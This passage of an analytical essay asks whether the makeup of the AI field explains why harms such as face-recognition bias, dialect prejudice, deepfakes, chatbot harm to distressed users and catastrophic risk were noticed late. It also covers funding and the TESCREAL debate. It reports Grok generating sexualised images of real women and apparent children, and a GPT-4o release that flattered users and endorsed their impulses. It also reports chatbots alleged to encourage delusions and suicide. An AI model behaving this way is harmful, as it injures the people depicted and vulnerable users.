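Counting papers can show that a subject is missing, but not why. We can learn more about the reasons from individual harms, because we can often find out who first warned about them, who could have warned sooner and how developers reacted. Four of the five harms below have already happened, and the fifth is a possible catastrophe caused by AI. In each case, the makeup of the field might explain the delay, but so might other factors: the problem was expensive to fix, companies had a reason not to look for it, or it was hard to detect.

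### Facial analysis and darker-skinned women

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Two were American (Microsoft and IBM) and one was Chinese (Face++). The test used official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist confirmed their skin types. The table shows how often each product was wrong in spring 2017.

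| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

An error rate of about 35% is very poor, since random guessing would be wrong half the time. Microsoft's product was wrong about only 6.3% of all the faces, so its overall accuracy hid the problem. On the South African photos, its only errors were on darker-skinned women. Those photos were comparable in quality to the European ones, so poor photos from African parliaments don't explain the problem.

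The standard test sets also made the failure easy to miss. One of them, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, contained 500 people, of whom 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A product could have misjudged all 22 and still scored above 95%.

Warning signs appeared before *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study which found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. In 2015, a US government test of nine gender classifiers found that all were less accurate for women, but the test photos came from ten places, none in Africa or the Caribbean. Anyone with a balanced set of photos could have run the *Gender Shades* test years earlier.

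Personal experience seems to have mattered here. Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has described how face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. A white man using the same software would not have had this reason to suspect a problem with it.

The companies fixed much of the problem quickly, so cost and difficulty are poor explanations for the delay. All three released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. By August 2018, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, still misjudged 31.4% of darker-skinned women. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Clarifai, which also had not been publicly audited for this task, had notably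 larger gaps than its competitors. Public embarrassment appears to have made companies act.

The makeup of the field is therefore a good explanation for why nobody had looked, but the field's whiteness is not. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++, a Chinese product, because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tended to work best on their own populations. Face++ had the lowest error rate of the three products on darker-skinned men, but it failed on darker-skinned women about as often as IBM's product did. Skin colour may not have been the direct cause of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training photos might have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender, and *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites an analysis that found skin type had little effect by itself.

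### From guessing sex to finding suspects

Recognising who someone is is a different task from guessing their sex, and a false match can get an innocent person arrested. In 2019, the US government's standards institute, NIST, tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, the algorithms often produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

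Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, and NIST found that several Chinese algorithms reversed the usual pattern for East Asian faces. Developers may notice failures on people like themselves. They may also have had more photos of Asian people, or customers who would have rejected a product that failed on Asian faces. NIST's Patrick Grother pointed to training data as a possible reason, but the tests did not examine causes.

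The gaps were not inevitable. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, looked at the 17 most accurate algorithms for matching two photos, with each set to produce false matches for 0.01% of white men. More than half had false match rates of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. Those rates could still be up to three times the rate for white men, but a buyer who cared about the difference could choose a product with very few false matches for these groups.

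British police search more than 19 million custody photos for faces from sources such as security cameras. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, government-commissioned tests found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. These rates are for a lower matching threshold, which produces more matches, both correct and incorrect.

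Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a correction because the more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

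The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In November 2026, police inspectors found that the software in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. The problem had been widely known for eight years by then. Ignorance may explain the delay before 2018, but incentives explain the British case.

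### Prejudice against African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, in which "she be running" means she runs regularly. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models tweets in this dialect and the same tweets in standard American English. They asked the models what the writer was like and compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race.

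The 12 models tested, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with words such as "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, it produced words such as "passionate" and "intelligent". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of other defendants. Among murderers, they sentenced 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of the others to death.

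The prejudice was already in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so about five years passed before anyone showed it. The test drew on earlier work. Psychologists had used its method, in which listeners judge the same message in two languages or dialects, since 1960. Linguists had studied the dialect since the 1960s, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, and the paired tweets had been available since 2020. Other researchers had already shown that language software worked poorly for speakers of the dialect.

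Hofmann and colleagues think developers missed the prejudice because they were testing for open racism. Developers filtered open racism out of the training data and taught models to avoid it because most people know it exists, but far fewer people know about prejudice against a dialect. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024), Kalluri accused companies of playing "whack-a-mole" by fixing only what critics had already pointed out. Larger models also showed less open racism but more prejudice against the dialect, so the usual signs of progress were misleading.

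A team with more Black members might well have thought of the test sooner. But the researchers clearly had relevant expertise. Sharese King, one of the two lead researchers, is a sociolinguist who had already found that people judged a speaker more criminal if he gave his alibi in the dialect. A company could have hired a linguist of any background to run a similar test. One of the study's funders was a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, which complicates the idea that people worried about catastrophe ignore racism.

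### Do newer models still show it?

The prejudice has persisted in every group of newer models that researchers have tested this way, though not in every measurement. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to score tweets for 12 traits. Most of the differences between dialects were small or moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time. The differences grew when the models saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, as a model might when ranking job applicants. In DeepSeek-V3, they grew by about half on average.

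Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the prejudice by training Llama to score both versions of a tweet equally. This narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others, and it worked less reliably when the model compared tweets side by side. The difficulty of removing the prejudice therefore partly explains why it persisted after 2024, but not why nobody looked for it before then.

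*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) provides the most useful evidence about the makeup of developers. Abdullah and Orji tested ten models from Western, Middle Eastern and East Asian developers on descriptions of tenants, neighbours and roommates. They took each word's log-probability after a sentence in dialect and subtracted its log-probability after the same sentence in standard American English. For Nigerian Pidgin, the average difference for negative words about tenants was 0.181, which makes such words about 20% more likely after the Pidgin sentence (e^0.181 ≈ 1.20).

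All ten models associated African American English with negative words about roommates, and nine did so for neighbours. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those the researchers got from trivial differences such as liking red or blue. Abdullah and Orji blame the web text that all developers use rather than the culture of any particular developer. This fits the models' treatment of standard Nigerian English, which they associated with better tenants than standard American English. A simple dislike of Nigerians or Black people would not produce that result. (A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.)

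Other evidence is mixed. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two small models from Google and Alibaba almost never refused requests written in dialect, but refused more often when a user said he was Black. The dialect speakers also received more negative content on sensitive subjects. They cite an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic quality filters remove it.

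None of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, but they show that changing who builds a model isn't enough to prevent the prejudice if everyone trains on similar text. The makeup of the field better explains why the prejudice was discovered late than why it exists.

### Sexual deepfakes

Pornographic deepfakes were noticed quickly. In December 2017, Samantha Cole reported for Motherboard that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos with freely available machine learning software. In its 2019 report *The State of Deepfakes*, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Everyone shown on the pornographic sites it studied was a woman.

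Women had also experienced an older version of the problem. In the early 2010s, Noelle Martin, an Australian, found pornographic images with her face edited into them, and she later campaigned to change the law. The researchers making it easier to generate and swap faces could have asked her, or other women this had happened to, what people would do with the technology.

Prevention came late, and developers with similar staff made very different choices. Before OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it removed explicit images from the training data, and at first it didn't let users edit photos of real people's faces. A few months after that release, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, with a filter that users could switch off. Both companies belonged to the same mostly male industry, so the share of men can't explain why one was more careful than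 the other.

The same is true of the largest scandal so far. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its image and video generator a "spicy" mode, and journalists quickly showed that it would produce topless videos of Taylor Swift. Around New Year, users of X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in ordinary photos, and it often complied in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

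By then the danger was more than eight years old, and xAI's competitors had rules against it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the feature in January 2026. A company that offers sexual images as a selling point has a commercial reason to keep its rules loose. More women in senior posts might have stopped the release, but xAI did not lack information about the danger, because there had been many public warnings that it missed or ignored.

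Legislators were also slow. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without the consent of the people shown. It gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. A British law making it a crime to create them took effect in February 2026, after the Grok scandal.

Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude images of her, helped bring about the American law. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill after hearing from her family. That contact changed what he worked on, much as teaching women seems to have changed what male professors studied.

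### Children and distressed users

The chatbot case is the hardest to attribute to the demographics of AI developers. Children are the clearest example of a group AI companies don't employ, but no hiring policy could change that. Two of the best-known victims were American boys, Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Setzer's family sued Character.AI in 2024, and Raine's family sued OpenAI in 2025.

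Sex and race do little to explain why companies were unprepared for such cases, but age might explain more. The AI researchers interviewed in early 2022 were about 31 on average, so few of them can have had teenage children. But a company can find out that teenagers use its product even if none of its researchers have teenage children.

Men in or near the field had also given warnings. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to it could induce delusional thinking in normal people. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. The field lacked expertise in psychiatry and child development, which both women and men can provide.

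Companies had a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the model anyway because the measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

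The problem was also difficult to detect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, but a tester who read 1,000 users' conversations would expect to find only one or two. Safety tests have also mostly used short conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long ones.

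Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. If the states are right, the company failed mainly because of its incentives and testing.

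### The danger that outsiders pressed

Warnings of an AI catastrophe came long before the field took an interest in preventing one. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Few AI researchers followed up on these ideas. In 2009, a panel of leading researchers convened by the field's main American association was largely sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

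The people who warned of this danger through the 2000s were mostly outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree, co-founded a small institute in 2000 that came to focus on it, and Bostrom is a philosopher. Their circle was small and mostly male. It wasn't until May 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

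This history partly fits Crawford's account, since the people who gave the warning were mostly white men. But the researchers who dismissed the danger were also mostly men, and it would have killed them too, so being exposed to a threat wasn't enough to make them study it.

Professional incentives and the difficulty of studying the risk explain more than the field's makeup does. A researcher who said that success in AI might kill everyone would have been criticising the profession's main goal, and would have had no system to run experiments on. Yudkowsky and Bostrom didn't depend on machine learning conferences for their careers. Ordinary researchers may also have been less dismissive than the best-known sceptics. In the 2016 survey by Grace and others, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already as high as in 2023.

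This case doesn't establish that a homogeneous group can be good at finding neglected dangers. Shared ideas may have helped the group persist with an unpopular argument for 20 years, but they could equally have made its members overlook other dangers, and nobody knows what a more varied group of outsiders would have done. This case also differs from the other four because the catastrophe hasn't happened, so whether the field was late to recognise a real danger depends on whether the argument is right. Reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI about models that are hard to control make the argument look stronger than it did in 2015.

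### What the cases have in common

| Harm | Who pressed the case | Likeliest reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis errors | Two Black women in computer science | Nobody had looked, then weak incentives |
| Dialect prejudice | Linguists and computer scientists | Tests covered only open racism |
| Sexual deepfakes | Victims, journalists and a security company | Weak incentives to prevent it |
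| Harm to chatbot users | Parents and psychiatrists | Commercial incentives and poor tests |
| AI catastrophe | Mostly male outsiders | No experiments, and a threat to the field's goal |

Facial analysis supports the critics best. The people who found the harm belonged to the group it hurt, one of them had experienced it personally, and the test was cheap enough that lack of attention is the natural explanation for the delay. Victims also led the campaign against sexual deepfakes, but developers already knew about those. With chatbots, the parents spoke for children who couldn't speak for themselves, while Østergaard's warning came from professional knowledge. The dialect case also required knowledge of the subject, but not that the person who had it belong to a particular group.

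The field's makeup therefore seems to matter most when people outside the affected group don't see a harm but it is easy to test for once someone suspects it, and much less when the harm is public and someone profits from it. This would explain why a single audit led three companies to change their products within months, while eight years of publicity about deepfakes didn't stop xAI.

Five cases can't establish such a rule, particularly when people choose them after the fact. Facial analysis became famous partly because it fits the story. Harms that developers caught before release rarely become famous, and harms that nobody has noticed yet can't appear on any list. Suppose that 100 harms fell mainly on women or minorities and another 100 fell on everyone equally, and that developers were late to notice 40 in each group. The makeup of the field would have made no difference, but a critic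 could cite the 40 late discoveries in the first group as evidence that it did.

A fairer test would start with a random sample of harms from a source such as the AI Incident Database. For each one, researchers would record when the product appeared, when someone first reported the problem and whom it hurt, and only then find out who reported it. If harms to groups with few members in the field took longer to surface than equally serious and visible harms to other people, the critics would have much better evidence than famous cases provide. Even this sample would favour harms that reach the news, so researchers would also need to audit randomly chosen products for failures nobody had reported.

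## Do money, training and shared ideas explain the priorities better?

In several of the cases where harm was noticed late, commercial incentives or missing expertise explained the delay better than the field's demographic makeup did. The same could be true of the field's priorities in general. Donors, employers, university departments and a shared set of ideas can all steer researchers towards some threats, whatever their sex or race. But who gets the grants, jobs and introductions may depend on sex and race, so these explanations and the demographic one could both be true.

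### Who pays for the research?

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training for newcomers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

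Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The estimates add up to about $1.85 billion, with 54% coming from Coefficient. The true total for these funders is a little lower because some give through one another. The estimates also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

There are also fewer big donors than funds. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, is providing the rest.

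AI ethics has no donor of this size. The closest is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that promised $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That is about $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Members can choose among five areas (democracy, education, artists, work and personal security), according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, so not all of the money will pay for ethics research. Members also make some of the grants on their own, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, so part of the $500 million may be money they would have given anyway.

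Universities pay many ethics researchers' salaries, so nobody knows the true ratio between the two fields' budgets. Donations do not seem to determine how much each field publishes at conferences, where safety had only a narrow lead over ethics in 2025. But much safety money goes to non-profits that rarely publish there, and the huge grants of 2026 are too recent to have produced many papers.

### Do topics change when the money does?

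Funders can set topics directly. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient published a list of projects it wanted and, according to Manifund, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal on biased lending would fail at this stage and one on loss of control would get through, regardless of the applicant's race or gender.

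The collapse of one donor roughly tests how much the field depends on money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency business, gave large sums to safety groups. It dissolved that November when the business went bankrupt. Safety's share of conference papers still rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, according to Silva and Oduro. Losing one donor didn't stop the growth, but other donors remained, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy. A fair test would compare the groups that lost FTX money with similar groups that never received any.

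The evidence on individual topics is mostly anecdotal. Dan Hendrycks blamed the surge in mechanistic interpretability research partly on grantmakers. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, described how demand from students and funders drew academics into the subject. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Transformer.

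AE Studio's survey of effective altruists suggests that funders' priorities may differ from those of ordinary members. Most respondents rated AI risk "somewhat promising" as a cause but expected the community to rate it "very promising". AE Studio observed that funding matched these expectations more closely than it matched members' own views. Its explanation was that big funders cared more about existential risk than ordinary members did, and that members mistook the funders' priorities for everyone's. The sample was small and came from online forums, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain. But if AE Studio is right, recruiting different members would do little to change what gets funded.

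Donors can also discourage criticism without asking anyone to keep quiet. Cremer and Kemp say that some senior scholars tried to stop them from publishing *Democratising Risk*, largely for fear of offending funders. That is their account, and the paper was still published. However, Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which has published long criticisms of the field that Coefficient funds.

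A critic of the field could say that it is the donors' demographic makeup that matters. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried fit Crawford's description of affluent white men, although Tuna fits only part of it. With so few major donors, no statistical comparison could separate the effect of their sex or race from the effect of their individual opinions.

### What do employers let people study?

The best-known dispute over what an AI company would let its researchers publish was at Google in late 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. She had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudice they learn from web text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked to be told who had objected, among other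 conditions, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately.

Gebru says that Google fired her, and she linked the decision to the paper and to an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff. Google says that she offered to resign and that it accepted. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, said the team had submitted the paper for review only a day before the deadline, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. A manager also told Gebru that parts of her email were inconsistent with what Google expected of its managers.

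Whichever account is right, Google hired a Black woman who studied discrimination, and she chose to work on the kind of harm that critics say the field neglects. Her presence affected what the team studied, but her managers decided whether the work could appear under Google's name. The paper came out at FAccT in March 2021, and the dispute made it far better known.

Reuters reported in December 2020, a few weeks after Gebru's departure, that Google had also begun asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain topics, including software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. A rule like this slows research on discrimination for everyone at the company, and it most affects the people who want to do that research.

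Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, though the evidence is the recollections of two former researchers. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, and that this would probably be harder now. The other, who was anonymous, said that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

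Companies might also prefer some dangers to others. Lawyers can use a finding that a chatbot discriminates against job applicants against the company that made it. A warning that some future system could destroy civilisation can work as advertising, because the company can add that only a careful developer should build it. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". The incentive weakens once a company's own models become hard to control, because the warning then applies to its own product. This incentive also can't explain why people outside the companies, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, took up the subject years before companies had such products to sell.

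Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, think the industry's influence extends far beyond its own staff. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they write that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what researchers can say in computer science publications. The conference data don't support this as a general rule. In Silva and Oduro's count, 66% of the ethics papers appeared at the big machine learning and language conferences, where companies are among the main sponsors. There is better evidence that employers restrict their own researchers than that they restrict the whole discipline.

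### What does computer science reward?

Doctoral students in machine learning need conference papers to get jobs, and reviewers have a few weeks to judge each one. The easiest papers to judge report that a new method scores better than older ones on a public dataset. A threat therefore attracts papers when someone has found a way to score work on it.

Students of any background have good reason to choose projects that are easier to carry out. Suppose a student can either measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice when users disguise their requests, or study whether tenant-screening software leaves people homeless. The student can run thousands of chatbot tests in a night. The tenant study needs a landlord's cooperation, interviews with people who have been turned away, and months of waiting to see what happens to them.

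AE Studio suspected that something like this affects alignment research. The researchers it surveyed were most enthusiastic about interpretability and tests of what models can do. AE Studio suggested that progress on these topics was quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. The same researchers doubted that their field covered the range of plausible approaches well.

Training also explains the content of ethics research. Automated scores appear in 94% of safety papers, but also in 69% of ethics papers, even though ethics draws on more disciplines and probably has more women researchers. This may be why so many fairness papers compare abstract groups with no description of who is in them.

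Silva and Oduro argue that safety researchers exclude the kind of evidence that reveals harm to Black people. Of the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% use data from participants (compared with about 10% of ethics papers in general), 19% examine systems in use (about 5%) and 14% are audits (about 5%). These methods are more common in research on Black communities, but at least 46% of the 77 papers use none of them. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against African American English by running tests on language models, a method safety researchers already know. Training in computer science makes some racial harms harder to study, but it doesn't explain why safety researchers overlooked the harms they had the training to study.

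It explains even less about non-profits that don't depend on conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at conferences. Their reasons included not knowing how to write machine learning papers and already working with everyone they wanted to talk to.

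### A community with its own ideas

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They say four activities hold it together: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting when powerful AI will arrive, writing research papers, and running prize competitions.

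They illustrate this with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of AI and joins a university club. Its members read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discuss how to do the most good. The student takes a job at an AI company, reads safety papers on the community's forums after work, and realizes how much the community has influenced the student's life and how others think about AI. At each stage the student meets more people who rank the dangers in the same order. The same would happen to a woman or a Black student who joined the club and stayed.

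The community also chooses members partly based on whom it already trusts. To join the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, people must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, according to Transformer. The moderators say doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told the magazine that it was far easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger.

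Shared ideas explain well which dangers people in the field call most important. In the effective altruism movement's surveys, engagement with the movement predicted a preference for longtermist causes better than sex or race did. Shared ideas explain the conference papers less well, since a field devoted to preventing catastrophe published only 28 that were directly about it. Researchers may take their goals from shared ideas but choose projects that fit their training.

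### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) make the much bolder claim that a set of related ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. The seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL, are: transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human limits), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future). Extropians and cosmists want to spread new kinds of minds through space, singularitarians expect AI to surpass humans fairly soon, and rationalists are a community that Yudkowsky founded around better reasoning.

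Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes how Gebru and Torres connect these ideologies to eugenics. The early eugenicists, who followed Francis Galton, wanted to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres trace the other ideologies back to it. In the 1990s, genetic engineering revived the hope of improving human beings, this time within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see AGI as the latest attempt to create a superior being. They also quote prejudiced remarks by leading figures and point to the community's preoccupation with IQ. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by the research institute Gebru founded, says that racism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" and that its members use the language of safety to avoid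 accountability.

If this is right, ideas and race would not be competing explanations. People who rank others by intelligence and think some races are less intelligent would have a reason to take discrimination less seriously.

An idea's origin is weak evidence about the people who hold it now. Galton also pioneered correlation, which researchers now use to measure racism. Quotations from prominent people can't show how common their attitudes are either. About 55% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey called themselves politically progressive, which fits poorly with widespread sympathy for eugenics but doesn't rule it out. But Transformer reports that LessWrong, a forum many alignment researchers use, has hosted posts on "techno-eugenics".

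In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of the argument. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but both believe in elections. However, Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

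James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL idea from the left. They called it a conspiracy theory in an essay and later discussed their objections on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of tech elites, but say that each TESCREAL philosophy has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore.

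The TESCREAL theory also has trouble explaining which threats get studied, because it puts Andreessen and Yudkowsky in the same bundle even though they disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. Something else must explain why Yudkowsky fears it. Brennan thinks the two disagree about facts, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about that more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. But people rarely work out such an estimate alone. They take arguments and numbers from those they read and talk to, so their estimates depend partly on who is in their network.

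### Are these rivals to demography, or the way it works?

If organisations with mostly male staff were more likely to study loss of control, and most of those organisations were funded by the same donor, that funding could be a confounder or a mediator.

A confounder makes two things correlate by affecting both, even if neither affects the other. For example, a donor might pay organisations to study loss of control and to hire mathematicians, most of whom are men. The grant would then account for both the topic and the mostly male staff, and replacing half of the men with female mathematicians would not change the topic.

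A mediator is a step through which one thing affects another. For example, the donor might mostly fund friends, and male founders might be more likely to know him because they went to the same clubs. The grant would then be the mediator, since they would get it because they were men and would study loss of control because of the grant. Female founders would have missed the grant and perhaps studied something else.

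The invented figures below show how many of 40 organisations study loss of control. They fit both stories equally well.

| | Mostly male staff | Balanced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by the donor | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Not funded by the donor | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| All organisations | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

The mostly male organisations are about 21 percentage points more likely to study loss of control, but the gap disappears when we compare organisations with the same donor. This comparison correctly shows that the makeup of the staff has no effect if the donor is a confounder, meaning that it influences both who works there and what they study. But if the makeup of the staff affects which donor funds an organisation, and the donor then affects what it studies, the donor is a mediator and the comparison hides a real effect. Most studies that control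 for training, employer or beliefs have the same problem.

Funding can affect who works in AI safety, and who already works there can affect who gets funded. Coefficient recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If it succeeds, the researchers it adds to the field will be mostly men. But Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, and a process this quick probably favours people its staff already know or have heard of. The field's existing makeup could therefore affect where the money goes.

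Personal networks may recruit more narrowly than open competitions. Women were 31% of the applicants to MATS in summer 2026, but about a tenth of the alignment researchers AE Studio reached through the community's forums in 2024. The comparison is rough because the applicants wanted to enter the field, while the researchers were already working in it.

To separate the effects of funding and demographic makeup, researchers would first need to know the order of events. If organisations became more male after they received grants, funding was affecting their makeup. Makeup could also have been affecting funding at the same time, if mostly male teams were more likely to win grants for equally good proposals.

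The second test requires records of rejected applicants, and the largest funder has almost none. According to Manifund, Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, so nobody can list the people it overlooked. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund with open applications and 15 part-time evaluators, could run a better test by hiding applicants' names from a random half of the evaluators and checking whether women did better with that half. Because the field is small, some evaluators would guess who had written a proposal, which would make any bias look smaller than it was.

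Researchers could study employers' influence by following people who change jobs. If men and women both took up new topics after leaving OpenAI for a university, OpenAI had probably been keeping them from those topics. If they kept their old topics, and the women's topics still differed from the men's, the difference must have come from somewhere else, such as their training, their friends or their own experience.

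## If makeup shapes priorities, does that make the priorities wrong?

Even if the demographic makeup of the AI safety field affects which threats its researchers study, they might still be studying the right ones. A researcher may work on the risk of losing control of AI only because his friends do, and it may still be the greatest danger. But learning why people hold a belief can change how much weight their opinion deserves, and people with similar lives and training may all overlook the same thing.

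### Judging a belief by its origin

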